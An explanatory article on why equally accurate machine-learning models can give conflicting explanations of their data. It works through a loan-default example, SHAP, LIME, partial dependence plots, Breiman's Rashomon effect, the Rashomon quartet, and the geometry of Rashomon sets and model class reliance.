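# Why accurate models can misrepresent their data, and what this means for choosing a model

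## What does it mean for an accurate model to misrepresent its data?

A predictive model is a function that turns input variables, such as a borrower's income and address, into a prediction of an outcome, such as whether the borrower will repay. A training procedure fits the function to past cases, and developers then measure its test accuracy, which is how well it predicts cases outside the training data. Many of these functions are too complicated to read directly, so people who want to know which inputs matter run a separate explanation method on the fitted model. An accurate model misrepresents its data when it predicts well but the explanation is wrong about how the inputs relate to the outcome.

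Suppose a lender has two models of loan default. Both take two yes-or-no inputs: whether the borrower's income is low, and whether the postcode is in a poor district. The income model predicts a 25% risk of default for anyone on a low income and 5% for everyone else, whatever the postcode. The postcode model predicts 25% for a poor district and 5% elsewhere, whatever the income. In the lender's records, the two inputs nearly always have the same value.

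| Borrower | Number per 1,000 | Income model | Postcode model | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, poor district | 490 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Low income, better district | 10 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Higher income, poor district | 10 | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Higher income, better district | 490 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The lender cannot see the last column, but it can see a score such as the mean squared error. This is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. The income model has an expected error of 0.1175 and the postcode model 0.1183. Giving every borrower the average risk of 15% would score 0.1275, so the postcode model achieves more than nine-tenths of the possible improvement. On a real test set with these numbers of borrowers, the income model has the lower error only if more defaults occur among the ten low-income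 borrowers in better districts than among the ten higher-income borrowers in poor ones. This does not happen about one time in six.

The lender has two models that predict default about equally well, but it must still decide what drives default. It should check payslips more closely if income drives default, but they will be of little use if the district does.

### Outcomes, predictions and explanations

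The data-generating process is the real or simulated process that produces the outcomes from the inputs and chance. The table shows it as the column of true risks. A model is a different function of the same inputs, and each model has its own column. An explanation summarizes a model's column.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, distinguish the relation of inputs to outcomes (X → Y) from the relation of inputs to predictions (X → Ŷ). They reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that made substantive use of two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. By their coding, 42.5% of the papers treated an explanation of the predictions as evidence about the outcomes. A paper can easily make this mistake by reporting that a variable promotes the outcome, when a positive attribution means only that the variable raises the *predicted*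 outcome. The rate was 16.1% in the sample's leading journals.

### What the explanation methods compute

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input variable contributed to a model's prediction. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and adds one case's variables one at a time until it reaches the prediction for that case. For variables it has not yet added, it averages the model's predictions over values from the data.

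For a borrower on a low income in a poor district, the income model predicts 25%, compared with an average prediction of 15%. Adding the income first raises the prediction from 15% to 25%, and adding the postcode then changes nothing. Adding the postcode first leaves the prediction at 15%, and adding the income then raises it to 25%. SHAP averages the changes over both orders, so it attributes +10 percentage points to income and 0 to postcode. For the postcode model, the same calculation attributes 0 to income and +10 percentage points to postcode. In both cases, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

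The order makes no difference here, but it does in most complex models. The lecture slides *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)* use a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals from three inputs. For one day, adding humidity raises the prediction by 120 rentals if humidity comes first, lowers it by 27 after temperature, raises it by 91 after wind speed, and lowers it by 50 after both. Humidity's contribution is the weighted average of these changes, +34. Temperature contributes −1,654 and wind speed −322. The three contributions add up to the difference between the prediction for that day, 2,573 rentals, and the average of 4,515.

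When inputs are correlated, SHAP's results depend on how it fills in missing variables. According to the slides, practical versions draw the missing values from background data, regardless of the known variables. Lundberg and Lee instead defined the method with a conditional average, which fills in a missing postcode from borrowers with the same income. Under that definition, the income model's ten points split into 5.2 for income and 4.8 for postcode, and the postcode model's into 4.8 and 5.2. The two explanations are nearly the same, and each gives substantial credit to a variable that its model does not use. Researchers disagree about which version measures the right thing.

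*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed another method, LIME, which generates variations of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. For the loan models, the variations are the four rows of the table. A linear formula fits the income model exactly, with 20 points for a low income and 0 for the postcode. The formula for the postcode model swaps these two values. LIME gives 20 where SHAP gives 10 because LIME measures the effect of switching the input, while SHAP measures the distance from the average. With curved models, the result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses around the case, and the textbook chapter *LIME* shows an example in which changing the width reverses the sign of the effect.

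*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average prediction as one variable changes. To draw one for income, we set every borrower's income to low, leave the postcodes as they are, and average the predictions, then repeat this with higher income. The income model's average prediction is 25% at low income and 5% at higher income. The postcode model's average is 15% at both, so its plot is a flat line.

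That calculation also shows where the disagreement comes from. Setting everyone's income to low creates 500 low-income borrowers in better districts, but the records contain only ten. LIME and the practical form of SHAP also evaluate the model on such combinations, which have a weight of only 2% in test accuracy. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* warns that averaging over weight at a height of two metres can include people under 50 kilograms. It also describes the plotted effect as causal for the model, though not necessarily for the real world.

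### Two kinds of fidelity

Model fidelity is how well an explanation matches what its model does, and data fidelity is how well it matches the relations in the data-generating process. Leaving aside the conditional version of SHAP, every explanation above has model fidelity, but only the income model's explanation also has data fidelity.

In most papers on explainable AI, "fidelity" and "faithfulness" refer to model fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches the model. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for "local fidelity", meaning that an explanation must match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed definitions in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and settled on a similar meaning, but complained that papers are inconsistent about which word they use for which property. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) still defines fidelity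 in terms of the model's reasoning. Engineers who build simulations can use the word in nearly the opposite sense. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) defines a model's fidelity as the information it holds about reality.

Below, "data fidelity" means what several sources call alignment with the data or with the data-generating process. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, separates fidelity from a related term, "plausibility". It measures plausibility against the judgement of human experts, such as where a radiologist would look for pneumonia. Experts can also be wrong about the data-generating process, so an explanation could be plausible and still lack data fidelity.

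Wang and colleagues measure data fidelity in two ways. To test direction, they change one input while holding the others fixed, and check whether the attribution moves the same way as the true outcome. If the true outcome hardly changes, the attribution should hardly change either. To test strength, they rank the variables by importance in the explanation and in the true process, then compute the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −1 to 1. With the practical version of SHAP, the income model passes the direction test for both inputs and scores 1 on strength, while the postcode model fails the direction test for both inputs and scores −1 on strength.

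The phrase "the relations in the data-generating process" covers more than one kind of relation. Postcode alone helps predict a borrower's risk, since 24.6% of borrowers in poor districts default, against 5.4% elsewhere. Once income is known, postcode adds no further information. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, call these unconditional and conditional association, and point out that no single importance score can reveal both. A reader would naturally take the postcode model's explanation to mean that postcode still matters once income is known, which is false in this example.

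The two fidelities need separate scores. An explanation method that credited income whatever the model would have perfect data fidelity in this example, but it would completely misdescribe the postcode model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) makes this point with two linear models, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on a pair of inputs and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Scoring explanations against one fixed ground truth rewards the same explanation for both models, although they weigh the inputs differently.

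An explanation is stable if it changes little when one resamples the data or retrains the model. Stability doesn't guarantee either kind of fidelity. For example, a training procedure that always dropped income in favour of postcode would give a very stable but wrong explanation.

### The argument and its two strengths

The two loan models belong to what researchers call a Rashomon set: all models, of the kinds considered, whose error is within a chosen small margin of the best one. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, by way of the statistician Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect". With $F$ for the kinds of model considered, $L$ for the error, $f^*$ for the best model and $\epsilon$ for the margin, *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes the set as

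$$R(F, f^*, \epsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

The analyst chooses the margin, and the postcode model is in the set at $\epsilon = 0.001$ but not at $\epsilon = 0.0005$. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures the margin from a reference model that the analyst also chooses, such as a decision rule already in use at a hospital.

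The case against trusting an explanation because its model is accurate then runs as follows.

1. Test accuracy constrains a model's predictions on cases like the test cases.
2. Many different functions satisfy that constraint about equally well.
3. An explanation describes the function.
4. So test accuracy alone does not vouch for the explanation's data fidelity.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that many functions fit equally well, which is truer of some problems than others. If the thousand borrowers were spread evenly, 250 to each row of the table, the postcode model's expected error would rise to 0.1375, worse than giving everyone the average risk, so accuracy would rule it out. When many models do fit equally well, a better explanation method doesn't help, because even a perfect explanation describes only one of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026)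 calls that model an arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, since another training run could have produced a different one. The model can also be chosen deliberately. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) uses the term "explanation hackability" for the freedom to pick the model whose explanation one prefers to report, without losing performance.

Accuracy seems to be some evidence that a model represents the process behind its data, though it isn't enough alone. A model that predicts badly has missed something about the process or learned something false. Ewald and colleagues regard studying a predictive model as a workable substitute for direct knowledge of the process, particularly when the model's error on new cases is small. Fisher and colleagues similarly hope that some of the well-performing models rely on a variable as much as the true process does. They propose studying the whole set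 of them because we can't tell from their scores which models those are.

People who accept the argument may be accepting a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that an accurate model can have an explanation with poor data fidelity. The loan example proves this, and real cases are easy to find. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A feature like this, which predicts the outcome in the collected data but fails when conditions change, is called a shortcut.

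The strong claim is that accurate models misrepresent their data often enough, and badly enough, to change how people should choose models. A constructed example can't establish this, because it depends on how far equally accurate models differ on real data, how much of the difference comes from the explanation methods, and what the user wants the model for. The postcode model gets the risk wrong for twenty borrowers in a thousand, so a lender that only ranks applicants from the same population loses little by using it. But it would badly mislead a lender that wants to know whether moving to a better district makes a low-income customer safer. It predicts that the risk falls from 25% to 5%, when the true risk stays at 25%.

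## How can equally accurate models tell different stories?

Statisticians have long known that several models can fit the same data. Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), which describes two ways of working with data. Data modellers assume a formula for how nature produces the outcomes, estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat nature as a black box and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman was an algorithmic modeller, and he used the Rashomon effect mainly as an argument against data modelling.

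### Breiman's Rashomon effect

To illustrate how many different equations can have about the same error, Breiman used a linear regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and he wrote out three possible equations whose errors are within 1% of each other. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third.

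Besides those illustrative equations, Breiman reported experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data and regrew a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

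He concluded that data modellers can't use a good fit to establish how nature works. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about the mechanism, even when both models pass all the standard checks. One possible fix he suggested was to average many competing models, which makes the result more stable and often more accurate.

Averaging doesn't settle which account is right, though. Fisher and colleagues replied that there may also be many different averaged models that fit equally well. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) compared the problem to a causal question that the data can't answer, where averaging contradictory answers rarely gives the right one. In the loan example, averaging the income model and the postcode model gives an expected error of 0.1177, between those of the two originals. For a low-income borrower in a poor district,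 SHAP then attributes +5 percentage points to income and +5 to postcode, which is wrong even though one of the original models gave the right account.

Breiman argued that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. He supported this with data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression lowered this to 17.4%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many randomized decision trees, lowered it to 12.3% and identified two important variables that the regression had missed. But his argument doesn't help anyone choose between two equally accurate models.

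### The Rashomon quartet

Biecek, Baniecki and Krzyziński (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built a dataset on which four common types of model score the same but describe the data differently. They took the idea from Anscombe's quartet of 1973, four datasets with the same summary statistics but very different plots. Because they generated the data themselves, we can check each model against the formula:

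$$y = \sin\left(\frac{3x_1 + x_2}{5}\right) + \varepsilon$$

The three inputs follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1/3. There are 1,000 observations for training and another 1,000 for testing.

In the formula, $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$, and $x_3$ has no effect. The outcome rises with $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the middle of the data and levels off towards the extremes. It falls as they increase only for the roughly 5% of observations where the sine has passed its peak or trough.

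All four models reach an R² of 0.729, which is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. Their root mean squared error (RMSE) is 0.354. Even the true formula would have an RMSE of about 0.333, because nobody can predict the noise. The models therefore come close to the best possible score, with these accounts of the inputs:

| Model | Account of the inputs | Comparison with the formula |
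|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The outcome rises steadily with $x_1$, less steeply with $x_2$, and falls very slightly with $x_3$ | Nearly right about the weights, wrong about the shape |
| Decision tree | Only $x_1$ matters, and the outcome rises in steps | Right to omit $x_3$, wrong to omit $x_2$, wrong about the shape |
| Random forest | All three inputs have similar effects | Wrong about $x_3$, and about the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
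| Neural network | The outcome follows a smooth curve in $x_1$, and both rises and falls with $x_3$ | Right about the shape for $x_1$, wrong about $x_3$ |

The linear regression has one fixed slope for each input, so it can't level off. The online teaching module *The Rashomon Quartet* reports slopes of 0.485 for $x_1$, 0.143 for $x_2$ and −0.031 for $x_3$ from a rerun of the quartet. The ratio of the first two is close to the true 3 to 1. The slope for $x_3$ is about the size of its standard error, so a careful analyst would report no clear effect. When inputs are this strongly correlated, an error in one slope can offset an error in another with little change in the predictions.

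A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, choosing the one most strongly related to the outcome, which here is $x_1$. Once $x_1$ is known, the remaining variation in $x_2$ shifts the quantity inside the sine by a standard deviation of only 0.09, which is small compared with the noise. Biecek and colleagues also limited the tree to three levels and didn't let it split groups of fewer than 250 observations, so it has at most eight steps and little chance of finding a small effect.

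The random forest averages 100 trees and considers only one randomly chosen input at each split, which is $x_3$ about a third of the time. Splitting on $x_3$ improves the predictions because $x_3$ is a good substitute for the other two inputs, so the forest responds to all three in much the same way. Breiman, who preferred random forests to other methods, saw it as an advantage that their importance measure detects both of two correlated variables. In the quartet, the same tendency makes $x_3$ appear important even though it has no effect on the outcome.

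The neural network has two hidden layers, of eight and four units, and 73 adjustable weights. It can bend to follow the sine, but it can just as easily bend where it shouldn't. Once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known, $x_3$ varies with a standard deviation of only 0.38, so the data contain few cases where $x_3$ changes alone. Few observations lie at the extremes, so errors there hardly affect the average. The network can therefore learn a false curve for $x_3$ with almost no effect on its score.

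Biecek and colleagues chose a curve and correlations that would make the models behave differently, then adjusted the coefficients by hand over a few dozen attempts until the errors agreed to two decimal places. They then tried about a thousand random seeds for the training data to bring the scores closer still, but did not tune the test set. The quartet shows that four equally accurate models can differ this much, but not how often this happens, because the dataset was built to produce it.

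### A line and a step with the same error

The appendix to the quartet paper gives a simpler case, the "Rashomon couple", in which one can calculate exactly when two models tie in accuracy. The outcome is a power of a single input, $x^\theta$, and the exponent $\theta$ controls how curved the relation is. One model is a straight line and the other is a decision tree with a single split. Each has one coefficient.

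Let $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1. For positive $x$ the outcome is $x^\theta$, and for negative $x$ it is the mirror image, $-|x|^\theta$. The line predicts $b_1x$. The tree splits at zero and predicts $b_0$ on the right and $-b_0$ on the left. Because both halves are symmetrical, it is enough to compute the mean squared error for $x$ between 0 and 1. For the line it is

$$\int_0^1 (x^\theta - b_1x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{2\theta+1} - \frac{2b_1}{\theta+2} + \frac{b_1^2}{3}$$

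The best slope is $b_1 = 3/(\theta+2)$, and putting it back into the formula gives the smallest error the line can have:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{2\theta+1} - \frac{3}{(\theta+2)^2}$$

For the step, the same calculation gives a best height of $b_0 = 1/(\theta+1)$ and an error of

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{2\theta+1} - \frac{1}{(\theta+1)^2}$$

The two errors are equal when $\theta + 2 = \sqrt{3}(\theta+1)$, which gives $\theta = (\sqrt{3}-1)/2 \approx 0.366$. Both models then have a mean squared error of $7/\sqrt{3} - 4 \approx 0.041$ and account for about 93% of the variation in the outcome. The line has a slope of 1.27, and the step jumps from −0.73 to 0.73.

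Suppose someone uses these models to decide whether to raise $x$ from 0.5 to 1. The line predicts a gain of 0.63 and the step predicts none, while the true gain is 0.22. If $x$ rises from −0.1 to 0.1 instead, the line predicts a gain of 0.25 and the step predicts 1.46, while the true gain is 0.86. The line overstates the first gain and understates the second, and the step does the reverse.

The models disagree only because neither can represent the true curve. The example has no noise, correlated inputs or shortage of data. The exact tie depends on the curve chosen. With a cube root ($\theta = 1/3$), the step has the lower error, 0.0375 against 0.049. A tree with more splits would have much lower error than both models.

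### What causes the disagreement

Several models can score nearly the same when inputs are correlated, data are noisy, samples are small or the model family is too restrictive. The choice of regularisation and random seed then helps determine which of those models the analyst gets.

Breiman's hepatitis data contain two highly correlated inputs. An earlier analysis had selected four important variables out of 19. When the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 resampled versions of the data, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of the samples. Breiman found that variable 12, one of the four, was highly correlated with variable 17. Either one alone predicted survival with an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better. A procedure that selects only a few variables will therefore tend to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps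 will depend on the sample.

Noise makes a wrong model harder to rule out. If every low-income borrower in the loan example defaulted and nobody else did, a single low-income borrower in a better district would refute the postcode model. With the true risks in the example, no single borrower can refute it.

Noise also has a less direct effect, which *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) set out and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Noise makes measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models overfit. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and a larger fraction of these score close to the best. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the result with credit histories from the scoring company FICO, for which several types of model predict default with 72–74% accuracy. Scrambling the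 variable for how much of their revolving credit people have used raises the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but doesn't change that of a two-layer additive model.

It is less clear how much disagreement remains without noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects less disagreement in problems such as image recognition, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. But D'Amour and colleagues found that image classifiers differing only in their random seeds scored almost the same on ordinary test images and differed substantially on pixelated ones. So low noise may reduce the number of good models without making the remaining ones alike.

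More data can help tell two models apart when they make different predictions in some cases. With 10,000 borrowers instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, the chance that the postcode model does at least as well as the income model falls from one in six to less than one in ten thousand. If income and postcode always matched, no number of borrowers would be enough to tell the two models apart. More data wouldn't help choose between the line and the step either, because their errors are equal over the whole curve.

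A model family that can't represent the true relationship in the data will get part of it wrong, and different families get different parts wrong. Rudin's example is using age to predict whether someone will reoffend. The risk should fall with age and then level off, but a linear model must use the same slope at every age. It will therefore misstate the effect for the young, the old or both, no matter how many cases it is trained on.

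Regularisation is a penalty that discourages a model from using large weights, and the analyst chooses its strength. A common version penalises the sum of the squared weights. If two genes carry the same information, a weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to the penalty, while a weight of 0.5 on each adds only 0.5 in total, so the penalty favours splitting the weight between them. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. The strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and never for the weakly penalised ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly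 penalised models and 87 for the weakly penalised ones. This kind of regression has only one solution for a given dataset and penalty, so within each split the penalty alone caused the difference.

Averaging explanations across penalty strengths hid the disagreement. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged over a conventional range of strengths and reported the top 50 genes, and none reported HMGCS2.

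Neural networks can disagree even when the data and all the settings are the same, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. They measured how many of the most important features two networks shared when both made the same prediction for the same case. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced less overlap than changing either the order of the data or which units were randomly switched off during training. It also usually left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, so a smaller Rashomon set can contain larger disagreements. On two image datasets, the choice of what to randomize made less difference.

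## How far apart can their explanations be?

For linear models, a short calculation shows how far apart the explanations can be. The distance depends on how much extra error the analyst tolerates and how strongly the inputs are correlated.

Suppose an outcome equals one input plus noise, $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$. A second input, $x_2$, has no effect on the outcome but has correlation $\rho$ with $x_1$. Both inputs and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. This is much like the loan example with continuous inputs, where $x_1$ corresponds to income and $x_2$ to postcode. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) also begins with two inputs like these, whose correlation is about 0.99.

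### The ellipse of good models

A linear model predicts $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. The true coefficients are 1 and 0, so the model's error in a single case is $\varepsilon + (1-b_1)x_1 - b_2x_2$. The noise is independent of the inputs, so the mean squared error is the variance of the noise plus the variance of the rest:

$$\text{MSE}(b) = 1 + (b_1-1)^2 + b_2^2 + 2\rho(b_1-1)b_2$$

The 1 comes from the noise and is present for every model. The remaining terms are the excess error. If the analyst tolerates an excess of at most $e$, the Rashomon set contains every pair of coefficients within that limit. These pairs fill an ellipse centred on the true coefficients.

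With more inputs, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. If $b^*$ holds the best coefficients and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the centred inputs, the set contains every $b$ for which

$$(b-b^*)^\top S\,(b-b^*) \le e$$

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) derives the same shape for a finite dataset, with the least-squares estimate at the centre and the sample covariances in place of $S$. Logistic regression has no such formula, but its Rashomon set is still convex. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) approximates this set by drawing random coefficients near the best ones, discarding those whose loss is too high, and fitting an ellipsoid to the rest.

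To find the range of $b_1$, suppose it is wrong by $d$. The model can offset part of the mistake through $x_2$, and the best offset is $b_2 = -\rho d$. This leaves an excess error of $(1-\rho^2)d^2$, so $d$ can be at most $\sqrt{e/(1-\rho^2)}$ in either direction. The general formula for coefficient $j$ is

$$b_j^* \pm \sqrt{e\,[S^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

The quantity $1/[S^{-1}]_{jj}$ is the variance that remains in input $j$ once the other inputs are known. If an input hardly ever changes on its own, the data say little about what happens when it does, and its coefficient can vary widely. With $e = 0.02$, the ranges in the example are:

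| Correlation | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | Error of the model that predicts $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 to 1.14 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 to 1.32 | −0.32 to 0.32 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 to 2.00 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 1.02 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the set includes three very different models. The $x_1$ model predicts $x_1$, which is correct, and has an error of 1.00 and an R² of 0.50. The $x_2$ model predicts $x_2$ and leaves out the real cause. The difference model predicts $2x_1 - x_2$, which doubles the effect of $x_1$ and gives $x_2$ a negative effect. The last two models each have an error of 1.02 and an R² of 0.49.

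The sum $b_1 + b_2$ lies between 0.86 and 1.14 for every model in the set, so all of them predict roughly the same change when both inputs rise together. But their predictions differ when only one input rises, and an analyst needs to know that effect before intervening on a single input.

Attributions have the same problem. Laberge and colleagues show that for linear models, the practical version of SHAP computes each input's attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. If both inputs are one standard deviation above average, the attribution to $x_1$ can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the attribution to $x_2$ from −1 to 1.

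These are the extremes of the set, and an ordinary regression will usually be much closer to the truth. With 1,000 training cases and a correlation of 0.99, least squares estimates $b_1$ with a standard error of 0.22, so it will almost never give $x_1$ a coefficient near zero. A procedure that keeps only one input is riskier, because with 100 training cases it will keep $x_2$ about one time in four.

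### How many test cases would separate the models?

An analyst who suspects that the $x_2$ model is wrong could compare it with the $x_1$ model on new data. The best way is to compute both squared errors for each case and average the differences. If the inputs and the noise follow normal distributions, the difference has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The mean is twice its standard error at about 800 test cases:

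$$\frac{0.02}{0.284/\sqrt{n}} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 808$$

Even with 808 cases, the observed difference will be less than two standard errors about half the time. The same standard requires 88 cases at a correlation of 0.9 and about 8,000 at 0.999.

The comparison is much harder if the two models come from different studies with separate test sets. The noise doesn't cancel because the cases are different, so each study needs about 41,000 of them. A published difference of 0.02 between two such models is weak evidence about which one is right, unless the test sets are very large.

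### Model class reliance

Most models have no coefficients that one can compare directly. Fisher and colleagues instead measure how much a model's error grows when someone shuffles one variable among the cases, which breaks its link with the outcome and with the other inputs. They define model reliance as the ratio

$$\text{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected error of } f \text{ with the variable shuffled}}{\text{expected error of } f}$$

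A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles its error.

For the $x_1$ model, shuffling replaces $x_1$ with the value $x_1'$ from another case. The error becomes $x_1 - x_1' + \varepsilon$, which has a variance of 3. Without shuffling, the variance is 1, so the model's reliance on $x_1$ is $3/1 = 3$. The $x_2$ model doesn't use $x_1$, so its reliance on $x_1$ is 1. For the difference model, the same calculation gives $8.98/1.02 = 8.8$.

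Model class reliance is the range of these values over the Rashomon set $R$:

$$\left[\min_{f \in R} \text{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in R} \text{MR}(f)\right]$$

With $e = 0.02$, reliance on $x_1$ ranges from 2.7 to 3.2 when the inputs are uncorrelated, from 2.0 to 4.3 at a correlation of 0.9, and from 1.0 to 8.8 at 0.99. At 0.9, the whole range is above 1, so every good linear model uses $x_1$, but at 0.99 the range includes 1, so an analyst can't tell from accuracy whether a good model needs $x_1$. All three ranges contain the true value of 3, because the true model is in the set, but they don't show where in the range that value lies.

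Part of the very high value for the difference model comes from the shuffling. At a correlation of 0.99, the data contain practically no cases with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, but shuffling creates some. The difference model predicts 6 for them, when the true average is 2. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which measures reliance only on the information that a variable adds to the other inputs. Shuffling $x_1$ only among cases with the same $x_2$ lowers the reliance of the $x_1$ model from 3 to 1.04 and that of the difference model from 8.8 to 1.08, while the $x_2$ model stays at 1. The models then look almost alike, as the two loan models did under the conditional version of SHAP.

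The range also depends on the kinds of model considered. For the linear regression in the Rashomon quartet, the ellipsoid formula gives a range of about ±0.09 around each slope if the tolerance is 1% of the regression's error. In every linear model in this range, $x_1$ matters most and $x_2$ has a positive effect. The larger differences in the quartet arise because the tree, the forest and the neural network aren't linear, so an analyst who studied only linear models would miss these differences.

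Fisher and colleagues regard computing the full range for neural networks as an open problem. Training several networks samples only part of that range. Laberge and colleagues trained five networks on simulated data and explained a prediction for which $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter equally in the true formula. The attribution was larger for $x_2$ in four networks and larger for $x_1$ in the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error. Averaging the five attributions would have wrongly made $x_2$ look more important.

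### What theory says about the size of the set

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) measures the size of a Rashomon set by its volume, and defines the Rashomon ratio as the fraction of models in the class that belong to the set. It shows that for least-squares regression, the volume depends on the inputs but not on the outcomes. The ellipse in the example has area $\pi e/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.06 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.45 at a correlation of 0.99.

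The ratio also depends on the limits set on the coefficients. If both coefficients can be anywhere between −3 and 3, the ellipse at 0.99 covers 1.2% of the class. If they can be between −10 and 10, the same ellipse covers 0.1%. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) estimates the ratio by drawing random models from a class and checking how many do well, but the analyst still has to decide how to draw them.

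A large set doesn't necessarily contain very different explanations. With uncorrelated inputs and a tolerance of 0.142, the set also has an area of 0.45, but the coefficients vary by only ±0.38 instead of ±1.0. Counting neural networks can mislead even more, because reordering the units within a layer changes the weights but not the predictions. The quartet's network has layers of eight and four units, so its units can be ordered in 967,680 ways without changing the function. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a version of the ratio that counts models with identical predictions only once.

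Several theorems link noise to larger ratios. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* assumes two classes, an error equal to the share of wrong predictions, and noise that flips each label independently with the same probability, below one half. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 14%. If noise flips 20% of the labels, their error rates become 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so with a tolerance of 3 points, the worse model enters the set. The variance of the better model's error in a single case also rises, from 0.09 to 0.19, which makes its true error rate harder to estimate from a sample.

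Noise works differently under squared error. Adding noise to $y$ in the linear example raises every model's error by the same amount, so a fixed tolerance of 0.02 gives the same ellipse as before. But analysts often set the tolerance as a percentage of the best model's error, as *Variable Importance Clouds* does. In that case, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 quadruples the tolerance and doubles the range of each coefficient.

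Noise also leads analysts to switch to simpler models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proves for decision trees, under further assumptions, that this switch raises the Rashomon ratio, and reports the same pattern on 19 datasets. The ratio rises because simplifying removes a larger share of the bad models than of the good ones, so the simpler class can have a higher ratio with fewer good models.

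A large ratio makes it more likely that a simple model is among the good ones. If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, a random selection of 526 will include at least one good model with a probability above 99%. Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody chooses a simpler class at random, so they prove a similar result for classes in which every complex model has a simple one close to it, if the loss is smooth. These theorems are about accuracy and simplicity, and they don't show that the simple model has data fidelity. The $x_1$ and $x_2$ models, for example, are equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

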